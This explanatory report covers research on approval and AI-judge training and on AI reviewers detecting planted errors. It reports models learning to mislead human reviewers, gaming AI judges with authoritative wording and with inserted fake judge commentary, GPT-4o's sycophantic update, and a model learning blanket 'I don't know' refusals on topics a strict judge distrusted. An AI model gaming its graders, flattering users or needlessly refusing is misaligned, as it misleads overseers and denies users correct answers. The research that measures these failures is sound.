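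The code kept only about the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of each passage, though the average passage had about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the question. It judged that 88.6% of the training passages and 86.4% of the validation passages did not.

The reward models had even less information. During approval training, they received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage, so they couldn't check whether a quotation was real and could only reward arguments that sounded right. The model being trained usually couldn't work out the answer, and its reward didn't depend on doing so.

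Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 can't take in such long texts. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during approval training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

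Because the researchers had changed several things at once, they also tested the newer model and instructions with the passage missing again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passages explain most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have prevented the fall, and the researchers didn't test which.

They retrained models in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. For the other reading setting, they only read the code, and found the same problem. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They think this could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect.

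The original team replied that they had made the supervision flawed on purpose, to study the effects. They had not prompted or trained the model to deceive anyone. They left out the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and many companies can't afford to train on long texts anyway. They accepted that people could disagree about where to draw the line between intended and unintended deception.

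Chandna and colleagues had two objections to this defence. The paper never mentioned the shortened or missing passages, which made the changes look like bugs. And in the earlier studies that inspired the design, judges who couldn't see the passage had other help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine.

### What is left of the result

The reviewers had the passage and three minutes, and they approved many more wrong answers after the model was trained. The experiment shows that a model can learn to mislead people from a reward that does not explicitly target misleading them. It also illustrates the problem with reviewers who see only part of a situation, because the reward models had no access to the evidence.

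However, the reading results are weak evidence about ordinary approval training, because most developers would try to give a model the text it has to answer questions about. When the model had that text, it could earn approval more easily by being right, as critics of the general argument would predict.

Still, the higher accuracy doesn't show that the effect went away, because the wrong approval rate can rise even as a model makes fewer errors. Finding out would require having people review the wrong answers that the corrected model still gives, which Chandna and colleagues didn't do.

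The programming result is the strongest remaining evidence. The model saw most of the problem descriptions in full, and its reward depended on running the code, so a correct program would always have earned the reward. Reviewers' wrong approval rate still rose by 18 percentage points. But this setting had only ten reviewers, the increase in their individual error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the reward came from two tests, not from people. A developer with better tests or more careful raters might see a much smaller effect.

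### Training against an AI judge

Experiments with AI judges avoid some of these difficulties. A judge can assess hundreds of thousands of answers. Researchers can also keep it unchanged during training, so if it wrongly approves answers more often, the answers must have changed.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two very small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school maths problems. The reward came from an AI judge that was given the problem and the proposed solution but not the right answer. Wang tested eight judges in 12 pairings of model and judge. Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions, then tracked how many wrong ones passed it.

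The table shows the results for the smaller model, which solved 33% of new problems before training.

| AI judge (billions of parameters) | Wrong approval rate at the start | After 100 to 150 training steps | Model's accuracy on new problems at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (1) | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 (7) | 27% | 89% | 21% |
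| Qwen2.5 (3) | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 16% | 47% | 33% |

The two weakest judges ended up approving nearly everything, while the model lost most of its abilities. Even the best judge approved about half of the wrong solutions, three times as many as at the start, and the model's accuracy didn't improve. Across all 12 pairings, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points during training.

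Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger model's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points, so the AI judges had prevented a real improvement. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it's unclear whether the best judge caused its lack of progress. Its collapse under the weakest judges can be attributed to them, because training on the answer key caused no similar collapse.

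One of the accepted solutions answers a problem about three children who drew pictures. It correctly calculates that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but adds these up to 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge in the table approved it. A hurried person might also approve it, because only the last line is wrong.

Judges held up better if they were better at telling right from wrong at the start (the rank correlation between initial sensitivity and how far a judge gave way was −0.69) and if they were the larger model in their family. Across families, size predicted this poorly, as the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters show.

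Zhou ran a similar experiment in which a four-billion-parameter model answered maths problems, judged its own answers and learned to prefer the ones it had approved. The model had to answer without much visible reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Its approval of its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, approval barely changed and accuracy rose slightly.

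After training, other judges also approved more of the wrong answers. A judge from the Gemma family approved 92% of them, up from 76%, and one from the Llama family approved 57%, up from 48%. Requiring three judges from different families to agree didn't prevent the increase. On average, the share of wrong answers that all three approved rose from 44% to 65%.

Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's did help. The same judge then approved about 1% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when Zhou only told it to recompute the solution. This works only when the judge can solve the problem itself and there is a definite answer to compare.

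The effect also depended on how often the model was wrong. With normal reasoning, approval of a model that was right about 84% of the time ended up only about 9 points above its accuracy. In a repeat of the experiment with a larger model from another family, approval became inflated in three of five runs and stayed level in the other two.

### A more capable model

The models in those experiments were far weaker than the ones developers deploy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a more realistic pairing of model and judge. They trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial system from 2025, on competition-style maths problems, and used a weaker commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. They chose a weaker judge because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

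Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to influence the judge by using authoritative language, skipping steps and sometimes calling the problem flawed. It also began to insert commentary written as if it came from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such commentary. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

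Removing noticeable errors from the model's original output would not easily explain that commentary. Kenton's team doesn't report how often the untrained model wrote it, but its spread to nearly every answer looks much more like a new behavior than anything in the programming experiment with human reviewers does.

Kenton and colleagues then had a second copy of the model criticise each answer before the judge decided. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed high. It reached 77.3% when the reward came from the answer key instead. However, the critic learned to exploit the judge's preference for long criticisms until the researchers imposed a word limit.

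### What carries over to new questions

A model that learns which wrong answers a judge accepts may not be able to use that knowledge elsewhere. Yue and Vance (2026) tested this in 814 training runs in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They taught models with seven or eight billion parameters to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always earned half a point. They trained the models on 750 questions and tested them on about 750 others.

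Rewarding wrong answers mostly affected the model's answers to those same questions. When a model answered a training question wrongly, the judge that had trained it accepted the answer 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. Yue and Vance also built an artificial grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions but 35% to 36% of those to new questions, which is what chance would produce.

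The judges' false alarms spread much further. One strict judge doubted answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. The training questions included only 12 such capitals that the model got right, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. The model then replied "I don't know" for 98% of the former capitals it had known but hadn't been trained on. When Yue and Vance prevented it from saying "I don't know", it still got 94% of them right.

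To confirm the cause, they set the verdicts on those 12 answers by hand and changed nothing else. With a grader about as lenient as the answer key, the model refused 5% of the questions about former capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them all. Neither accuracy nor the overall refusal rate showed that the model had given up on a whole category. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the loss, because the judges shared the doubt.

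Reviewers can also cause errors in a model by rejecting too much. The model may then leave things out, and people are particularly likely to miss omissions. A human rater who distrusts unfamiliar but correct material could similarly lead a model to avoid the subject.

The form of an answer also carried over. When a grader rewarded long answers, the model gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs. That may explain why models in the maths experiments became more convincing on new problems, but these models did not. A worked solution has steps and a style that can persuade a judge whatever the problem is, while a short factual answer has little besides the fact. If so, approval training should carry confident wording and plausible reasoning over to new questions much more readily than particular false claims.

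The experiment also used a penalty to keep the trained models close to their original behaviour. Without the penalty, between 22% and 94% of their answers to new questions changed, and accuracy fell by half in two runs with a lenient judge. Wrongly rewarded answers may therefore do more damage when developers restrain a model less.

### How far an AI judge can stand in for people

Developers increasingly use AI judges to provide the reward, and the usual form of approval training relies on a reward model that imitates people. In some ways, then, the AI judge in these experiments is more than a stand-in for human reviewers, and the results are direct evidence about the danger of training a model hard against such a system.

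Experiments that use a model as the judge are weaker evidence about what people would miss. A person would presumably notice an answer that contained a fake verdict from the judge. A person should also notice when a solution is incomplete, but one of Wang's smallest judges accepted 97% of the wrong solutions that were cut off at the length limit. Wen and colleagues point out that fooling a reward model is less harmful than fooling people, because people can still reject the bad answer when they see it.

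An error that fools one AI judge doesn't always fool another. Wrong answers that had fooled Wang's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge fooled a Llama judge hardly more often than the original ones did, although Zhou saw more transfer between model families. If blind spots differ this much between AI systems, we probably can't use them to work out exactly where people's blind spots are.

People also adapt, while the judges in these experiments stayed fixed. Someone who discovers that a model invents statistics can start checking them, and a developer can tell all the raters to do the same. But people also get tired and bored, and raters usually have only minutes to check a response. The AI experiments show that training pressure can worsen the effects of a fixed weakness, but none of them tested how quickly people would notice and correct their own weaknesses.

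### Sycophancy in deployed systems

Evidence from practice mostly concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them. According to Zhou, a 2023 study of sycophancy by Sharma and colleagues found that both people and the models trained to predict their preferences would favour a convincingly written answer over a correct one. The study came close to the question Wen and colleagues later asked. But when Sharma's team tested whether answers could mislead people, they explicitly told the model to deceive, so that test doesn't show what training does by itself.

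The clearest case in a widely used product was OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

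The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI's automated tests before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' approval over the testers' doubts and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

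This is good evidence that approval can rise while a model gets worse by its developer's own standards. It is less clear how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that separated the causes.

Sycophancy also differs from the errors that a careful reviewer misses. The users who pressed thumbs-up weren't checking facts, and many may have enjoyed the flattery without believing it. Chandna and colleagues distinguish user feedback from ratings by people developers pay to assess answers. They accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products, but doubt that the experiment with human reviewers shows how often training on paid ratings does the same.

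The company also recognised the problem within days of the release. One supportive answer can look reasonable, but the pattern becomes obvious when a model supports everything. An error in a specialised proof or safety assessment might produce no such pattern, and far fewer people would be able to notice it.

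## Can AI reviewers catch what people miss?

AI reviewers can catch some of the errors that people miss. In tests from 2026, the best ones found roughly 70% to 80% of the errors planted in research papers, and scientists have credited them with finding real contradictions that no other reviewer of the paper raised. But AI reviewers also have trouble spotting what a paper leaves out, and different systems often miss the same errors. Their criticism can still help a human checker who can tell a sound complaint from an invented one.

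### The planted-error tests

Few studies have run tests like Litvak's, which used 100 errors in psychology papers. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted mathematical errors, false claims, faulty reasoning and flawed experiments in papers from eight fields. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to a machine-learning conference, after checking that a reviewer could detect each one. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) used 115 papers from an existing collection, each with one logical error in a finding, result or conclusion.

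| Test | Best detection rate | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 81% | 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a one-sentence prompt |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 72% | 60% for the same model with a single prompt |
| Litvak | 71% | 30% for a commercial reviewing tool |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 71% | 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a one-sentence prompt |
| *To Err Is Human* | 60% | Only one system tested |
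| Fang and colleagues | 27% | 2% for the weakest system |
| Alharbi | 22% (average of two models) | 12% without an instruction to cross-check |

### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the gap comes from the choice of model. Zubeldia's team gave three leading models the same one-sentence request for a referee report. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Two small models trained specifically for reviewing found less than 3% in either field. Alharbi's low rates come from two models older than the three leading ones, and Fang's best system was built on a model with only eight billion parameters. Size can't explain the whole gap, though, because a model with 397 billion parameters found at most 21% of the errors in Fang's test.

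Detection also depends on the instructions. Alharbi nearly doubled the detection rate by adding a one-sentence instruction to check the abstract's numbers against the results and the claims about figures against the images. Zubeldia and colleagues compared three prompts. The first was only a request for a report, the second was 471 words long and named four kinds of error to look for, and the third contained nearly 6,000 words of detailed instructions. The table shows the share of planted errors each model found in the astrophysics papers. The figures in brackets show the share of each model's complaints about the unaltered papers that were false alarms.

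| Model | One sentence | Short list of error types | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% (9%) | 69% (17%) | 61% (3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% (1%) | 53% (19%) | 53% (5%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% (7%) | 21% (27%) | 37% (6%) |

With the short list, the models caught more errors but also raised more false alarms, much as people did in the Moses experiments when told to look for errors. With the detailed instructions, Claude and Gemini kept or increased that gain with few false alarms, which suggests that they were checking better. On the machine-learning papers, however, the detailed instructions raised the share of false alarms for all three models.

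Detailed instructions also led one system to use its tools. Claude Code, which can run programs and look up papers, found 29% of the astrophysics errors when asked only for a report and 61% with the detailed instructions. With those instructions, it found 91% of the numerical errors and ran 21 scripts it had written to check calculations. It wrote no scripts when asked only for a report, although it had the same tools.

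The kind of error also mattered. The next table compares GPT-5.5, given the detailed instructions, with Skepthical, a system Zubeldia's team built from several models and specialised checks.

| Kind of error | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, astrophysics | Skepthical, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported citations | 18% | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Numbers | 80% | 91% | 80% | 91% |
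| Mathematics | 76% | 91% | 74% | 78% |
| General, such as contradictions | 73% | 84% | 82% | 84% |

Catching many citation errors takes outside knowledge, because the paper under review may contain no sign that it misreports another paper. Skepthical always downloads cited papers and compares them with a selection of the claims made about them. Claude Code could have downloaded the same papers but never did. The comparison helped Skepthical considerably in astrophysics but not in machine learning, where the models had apparently already learned more of the literature.

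Errors further from the truth were usually easier to find. Across the ten systems that found a meaningful number of errors in the astrophysics papers, the average detection rate for numerical errors rose from 54% for subtle ones to 72% for blatant ones. General errors were an exception. The machine-learning reviewers caught 71% of the "subtle" ones, which were typos or repeated words, but only 45% of the supposedly clearer ones, such as a reference to evidence that the paper didn't contain.

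Finally, the studies counted different things as success. Fang and colleagues gave credit only if the final review listed the error among the paper's weaknesses. Their system keeps notes as it reads, and some of the errors counted as missed were in its notes but not in its review. Alharbi required a review to identify both where the error was and what was wrong. These differences make the 27% and the 71% hard to compare, as do the differences in models and errors.

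### False alarms and crowded papers

Most complaints from the better systems seem to be justified. In *To Err Is Human*, researchers confirmed 263 (83%) of the 316 mistakes that the AI checker had flagged in published papers. In Zubeldia's benchmark, fewer than 10% of most systems' complaints about unaltered papers were clearly wrong. The exception was mathematics, where the AI panel that assessed the complaints judged 30% to be false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A reader who can't follow the mathematics would have trouble telling the false complaints from the valid ones.

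Radiologists who find one abnormality become more likely to miss another. Zubeldia's team found no sign that a blatant error similarly distracted AI reviewers from the other errors in the same paper. The AI reviewers caught 45% of errors when the worst neighbouring error was blatant and 47% when it was subtle. Whether a system found one error was also a poor predictor of whether it would find another. But every altered copy contained four errors, so the experiment can't show whether systems would find more if each error appeared alone.

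### How AI reviewers compare with people

None of these tests gave human reviewers the papers with planted errors. Alharbi had human reviews of the papers, but those reviewers had seen the versions without the errors. Litvak's 71% isn't directly comparable to the 29% that BMJ reviewers caught, because the BMJ reviewers faced different errors in different papers, and some may have stopped writing once they had enough to justify rejection.

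The errors most similar across the human and AI studies are conflicting numbers. In Mahoney's accidental experiment, 43% of reviewers mentioned that the number of children didn't add up. GPT-5.5 found at least 80% of Zubeldia's numerical errors, which included figures that differed between the abstract and the body. Finding such conflicts is a plausible strength of AI reviewers, because they can compare every number in a paper with every other. But these results compare one mistake from the 1970s with a benchmark built for machines.

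Omissions seem to be a shared weakness. Every system missed the same seven of Litvak's 100 errors, and all seven were deletions. For one of them, Litvak removed a paper's statement that the authors had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions, and the information about whether they had registered their plans in advance. Without these, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the ones that worked. Litvak also cites a benchmark in which models had trouble identifying what was missing from a document even when they were given the complete original.

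Unlike most people, the models in Alharbi's test detected fewer errors and gave higher scores when they could see a paper's figures than when they had only the text. Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures the model had never received.

*Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (Gertz et al., 2024) compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with six radiologists on 150 errors inserted into radiology reports. GPT-4 found 83% of the errors, close to the radiologists' average, although the best radiologist found 95%. These high rates are unsurprising because radiology reports are much shorter than manuscripts and follow familiar patterns.

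In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of real papers from Nature-family journals. One scientist credited an AI reviewer with noticing that a paper had reported numbers in the wrong order, which produced a physiologically impossible value. Another wrote that only an AI reviewer had questioned a contradiction about whether a device had a protective coating. These examples show that AI reviewers can add something to human review, but not how often they do.

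Some models may be weaker at judging papers overall. In Alharbi's study, the conference's human reviewers gave clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clearly accepted ones 6.8. The two AI models, given only the text, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. Nguyen's team counted comments instead of using scores, and their best system made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs. The number of comments an AI reviewer makes may therefore reflect a paper's quality even when its score doesn't.

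### When does pooling reviewers help?

AI reviews are cheap enough to collect several for each paper. Litvak paid about 30 cents a paper for the best system, and all the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors. An extra reviewer adds less if it misses the same errors as the others.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of the errors. If their misses are independent, together they will miss only 9% of the errors (0.3 × 0.3). If they always miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing.

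| Rule for raising an objection | Independent mistakes: detection / false alarms | Fully shared mistakes: detection / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 70% / 10% | 70% / 10% |
| Either reviewer objects | 91% / 19% | 70% / 10% |
| Both reviewers object | 49% / 1% | 70% / 10% |

Pooling every complaint catches more errors but also raises more false alarms, and requiring agreement does the reverse. If reviewers make mistakes independently, both rules catch a larger share of errors than a single reviewer does. Litvak's 93 detections came with an unknown number of false alarms.

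Real reviewers fall between the two extremes. If *m* is the share of errors each reviewer misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then:

share missed by both = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

If *m* is 30% and the correlation is 0.2, 13% of the errors would get past both reviewers. If the correlation is 0.56, 21% would get past both, so the second reviewer would catch less than a third of the errors the first one missed.

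The benchmarks show the same shortfall. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, six models, each run in the same reviewing system, found between 33% and 72% of the errors. Together they found 83%, but would have found over 99% if their misses had been independent. Some errors are harder than others for every model, as they are for people. Running the same model again may add even less, since Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times and the repeat runs found no additional errors.

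### Shared errors among AI judges

Researchers have measured shared mistakes more precisely where AI judges choose between two answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, took five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and gave each two styles of prompt, which made ten judges. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21. The usual formula for the effective number of independent judges is:

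effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For ten judges with this correlation, it gives about 3.5. This figure measures how much statistical information the ten votes contain, but it doesn't mean that any three or four of the judges would do as well as all ten.

More accurate judges shared more errors. Hossain's team also tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies and chose the better answer 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the formula above, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Models from different companies shared about as many errors as three models from Google did, so mixing companies didn't help much.

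*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, though it did find that models from the same developer were more alike. Using a different type of AI judge may not avoid the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with judges called decision models, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

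Adding weaker judges can make a panel more varied without making it more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. On their main set of questions, the combined panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of only GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second set, where the leading models had little advantage over the weaker ones, the combined panel did best.

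Agreement among judges can't reveal a mistake they all share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this by splitting each judge's score into the answer's true quality, an error shared by all the judges, and an error specific to that judge. Averaging many judges' scores reduces the individual errors but not the shared one. Suppose three judges each give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer might deserve an 8, or it might deserve a 5 and contain something that leads every judge to add three points. The scores are the same in both cases, so only evidence from outside the panel can distinguish them.

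Reviewers that work in different ways may make fewer of the same mistakes. Skepthical was the best system at finding citation errors in astrophysics, and Claude Code was the best at finding numerical ones. On those two kinds of error, the correlation between what they detected was only about 0.04. Skepthical read the cited papers and Claude Code ran calculations, so they had different reasons to succeed or fail. A second reviewer that brings new evidence would probably help more than one that reads the same text with another company's model.

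### Plausible explanations lower an AI judge's guard

AI judges often see an answer together with an explanation of why it is right. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how such explanations affect the judges. They gave 14 AI judges questions about images, such as charts and medical scans, with 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones. The judges saw each answer with and without an explanation, but never saw the answer key.

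| | No explanation | Ordinary justification | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% |

The judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when those answers came with an explanation. They also rejected correct answers less often, so their sensitivity barely changed. The average rates imply a sensitivity, d′, of about 0.5 without an explanation and 0.6 with an ordinary one. The criterion, c, rises from about 0.5 to 0.8, which means the judges needed more evidence to call an answer wrong. People responded similarly to longer explanations in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

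Despite this change, overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the judges accepted more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. A developer would therefore learn little from a judge's accuracy about how many errors it would miss.

The explanations didn't have to be manipulative. Cai's team also wrote arguments using 41 persuasion techniques, and these lowered judges' rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.5 points, no more than an ordinary justification did. Text that looked like an explanation but had no content specific to the question made judges slightly more likely to object. The effect seems to depend on a specific and coherent case for the answer, which a capable model supplies by default.

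Judges accepted between 36% and 39% of even the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once those answers came with an explanation. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected slightly more wrong answers when they saw explanations. The effect was also smaller on easy questions, where the share of wrong answers that judges rejected fell from 84% to 77%.

Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, reduced the problem on average but didn't work for every model. Answering first had worked far better in Zhou's maths experiment, but it helps less when the judge's own answer is unreliable. These judges answered only about half of the main questions correctly.

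AI judges can be misled even when they can investigate the evidence for themselves. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, found that a false note from a supposed expert could lead these judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts.

### AI criticism as an aid to human checkers

An AI reviewer can help human reviewers without replacing them. Someone who would have read past an error may recognise it once a criticism points to the right sentence, because checking one specific claim is easier than searching a whole document. The question about the sea Moses parted helped people in a similar way.

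In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries of texts. People who saw its criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people without them. The researchers also found signs that models could recognise some flaws without putting them into words, much as Fang's system later left errors in its notes.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, paid people to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had just found it. A model trained to write such descriptions caught more of the inserted bugs than the people paid to review the code. This is direct evidence that an AI reviewer can catch planted errors that people miss, at least in code.

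But the critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer false ones. People therefore mostly filtered the critic's reports, which requires being able to judge whether a reported bug is real.

In debate, a related idea, two models argue for opposing answers and a person or weaker model decides. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. They could also see which quotations were genuine, so they didn't have to rely on the arguments alone. In the more recent Google DeepMind training experiment described earlier, a critic kept an AI judge accurate for longer, but no people took part as judges.

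Recent tests of AI reviewers provide more evidence about the criticisms than about the people who read them. Nguyen's team put their system online and collected feedback on 1,360 reviews. Users liked its comments 1.44 times as often as they disliked them, and complained mostly about false alarms and trivial points. These votes came from people who chose to use the tool, and an author may dislike a correct criticism or approve of a wrong one.

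Fang's system makes its criticisms easier to check by linking each one to notes on the paper. Two people examined 120 of the criticisms and found that the notes supported 98% of them. However, only 87% of the notes were faithful to the paper. In the others, the system had often taken a number from the wrong row or column of a table. A person who checked the criticisms only against the notes would miss these mistakes.

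None of these recent studies measured whether people find more errors with the AI reviewer than without it. People might find fewer of the errors that the AI misses. The breast-screening readers missed more of the cancers that the AI hadn't marked, and readers might similarly check a page less carefully when an AI reviewer leaves no comments on it.

### Would a critic trained on approval inherit the problem?

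A critic trained on human approval would probably inherit human reviewers' weaknesses wherever its raters can't tell whether its criticisms are right. Raters may find an accurate complaint about a difficult proof harder to follow than an invented one that is simple and confidently worded. Suppose they approve 60% of accurate complaints about hard-to-notice errors and 70% of plausible invented ones. By the share formula for approval training, each round would multiply the ratio of invented to accurate complaints by 0.70/0.60, or about 1.17, so the ratio would more than double after five rounds.

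Planted errors partly solve this problem. McAleese's raters could be told about the inserted bug, so they could give credit for a criticism that identified it even if they would never have noticed the bug themselves. This protects the training only for the kinds of error that somebody thinks to plant, and criticisms of anything else still depend on the rater's judgement.

Fang's results suggest that training on ratings can nevertheless make a reviewer better at finding errors. In one comparison, all the specially trained systems started from the same eight-billion-parameter model. Two that learned only by imitating existing reviews found 2% and 5% of the planted errors. Two that also received rewards, partly for reviews that an AI judge rated as detailed and well grounded in the paper, found 17% and 27%. Neither of these two was rewarded for finding planted errors, so reviews that looked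 thorough evidently were more thorough to some extent.

Experienced reviewers preferred the best system's reviews to those of every competitor on three of four measures of quality, yet that system failed to report almost three quarters of the errors. A rater who reads only the review can't see what it left out. Training on such ratings could therefore discourage false complaints that people can recognise, but do little to make the system report errors that neither it nor the rater would ordinarily notice.

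## How can an overseer measure and reduce what human reviewers miss?

An overseer can estimate how many errors reviewers have missed by planting some errors and seeing what share the reviewers report. The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones, and training an AI on reviewers' approval makes that more likely. Journals have tried to reduce missed errors by training reviewers or reminding them what to check, but this has achieved little. Giving someone the separate job of checking a few specific things has worked better.

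### Estimating the errors that remain

Software engineers have long had the same problem, because testing a program shows how many faults they have found but not how many are left. *Software Quality* attributes one solution, known as error seeding, to Harlan Mills, who described it in a technical report for IBM. The engineers plant faults in the program and assume that testing finds the same share of the real faults as of the planted ones. The same method works for reviewers:

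real errors in total = real errors found ÷ detection rate for planted errors

Suppose an overseer plants 50 errors in a set of documents, and the reviewers report 30 of them along with 24 real errors. The reviewers found 60% of the planted errors. If they also found 60% of the real errors, the documents contained about 40 real errors, and the reviewers missed about 16 of them.

Chance makes this estimate rough. Reviewers who find 30 of 50 planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 46% to 72%, which would put the total between 33 and 52. If they found six of only ten planted errors, the total could be anywhere from about 29 to 77.

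Planting more errors narrows the range but doesn't help if the real errors are harder to find than the planted ones. The table shows what the same result could mean.

| How easily reviewers find real errors, compared with planted ones | Detection rate for real errors | Real errors in total | Real errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally easily | 60% | 40 | 16 |
| Three quarters as easily | 45% | 53 | 29 |
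| Half as easily | 30% | 80 | 56 |
| A quarter as easily | 15% | 160 | 136 |

In every row, the reviewers found 30 of the 50 planted errors and 24 real ones, so the overseer can't tell from the counts which row is true. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a chapter in a software engineering textbook, calls the method's assumptions "troubling" and warns against placing much confidence in the result. It still says that an estimate with known weaknesses is better than a guess.

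A second method needs no planted errors. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. As *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* explains, Eick and colleagues applied this idea to software inspections, where the estimate can help a team decide whether to inspect something again. Two reviewers take the place of the two catches:

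errors in total = errors found by A × errors found by B ÷ errors found by both

Suppose reviewer A finds 24 errors, reviewer B finds 20, and 12 of these are the same. B found half of the errors that A found, so B probably found about half of all the errors. B's 20 errors would then imply a total of about 40. Together, the two reviewers found 32, so about 8 remain.

This calculation assumes that B is no more likely to find an error that A found than one that A missed. The assumption fails when some errors are harder to find than others, as they were in nearly every experiment with reviewers. Suppose a document has 30 easy errors, which each reviewer finds 70% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which each finds 6% of the time. Each reviewer finds about 24 errors, including about 15 that both find. The formula estimates that the document has 38 errors and the reviewers missed 5, when it actually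 has 80 and they missed 47.

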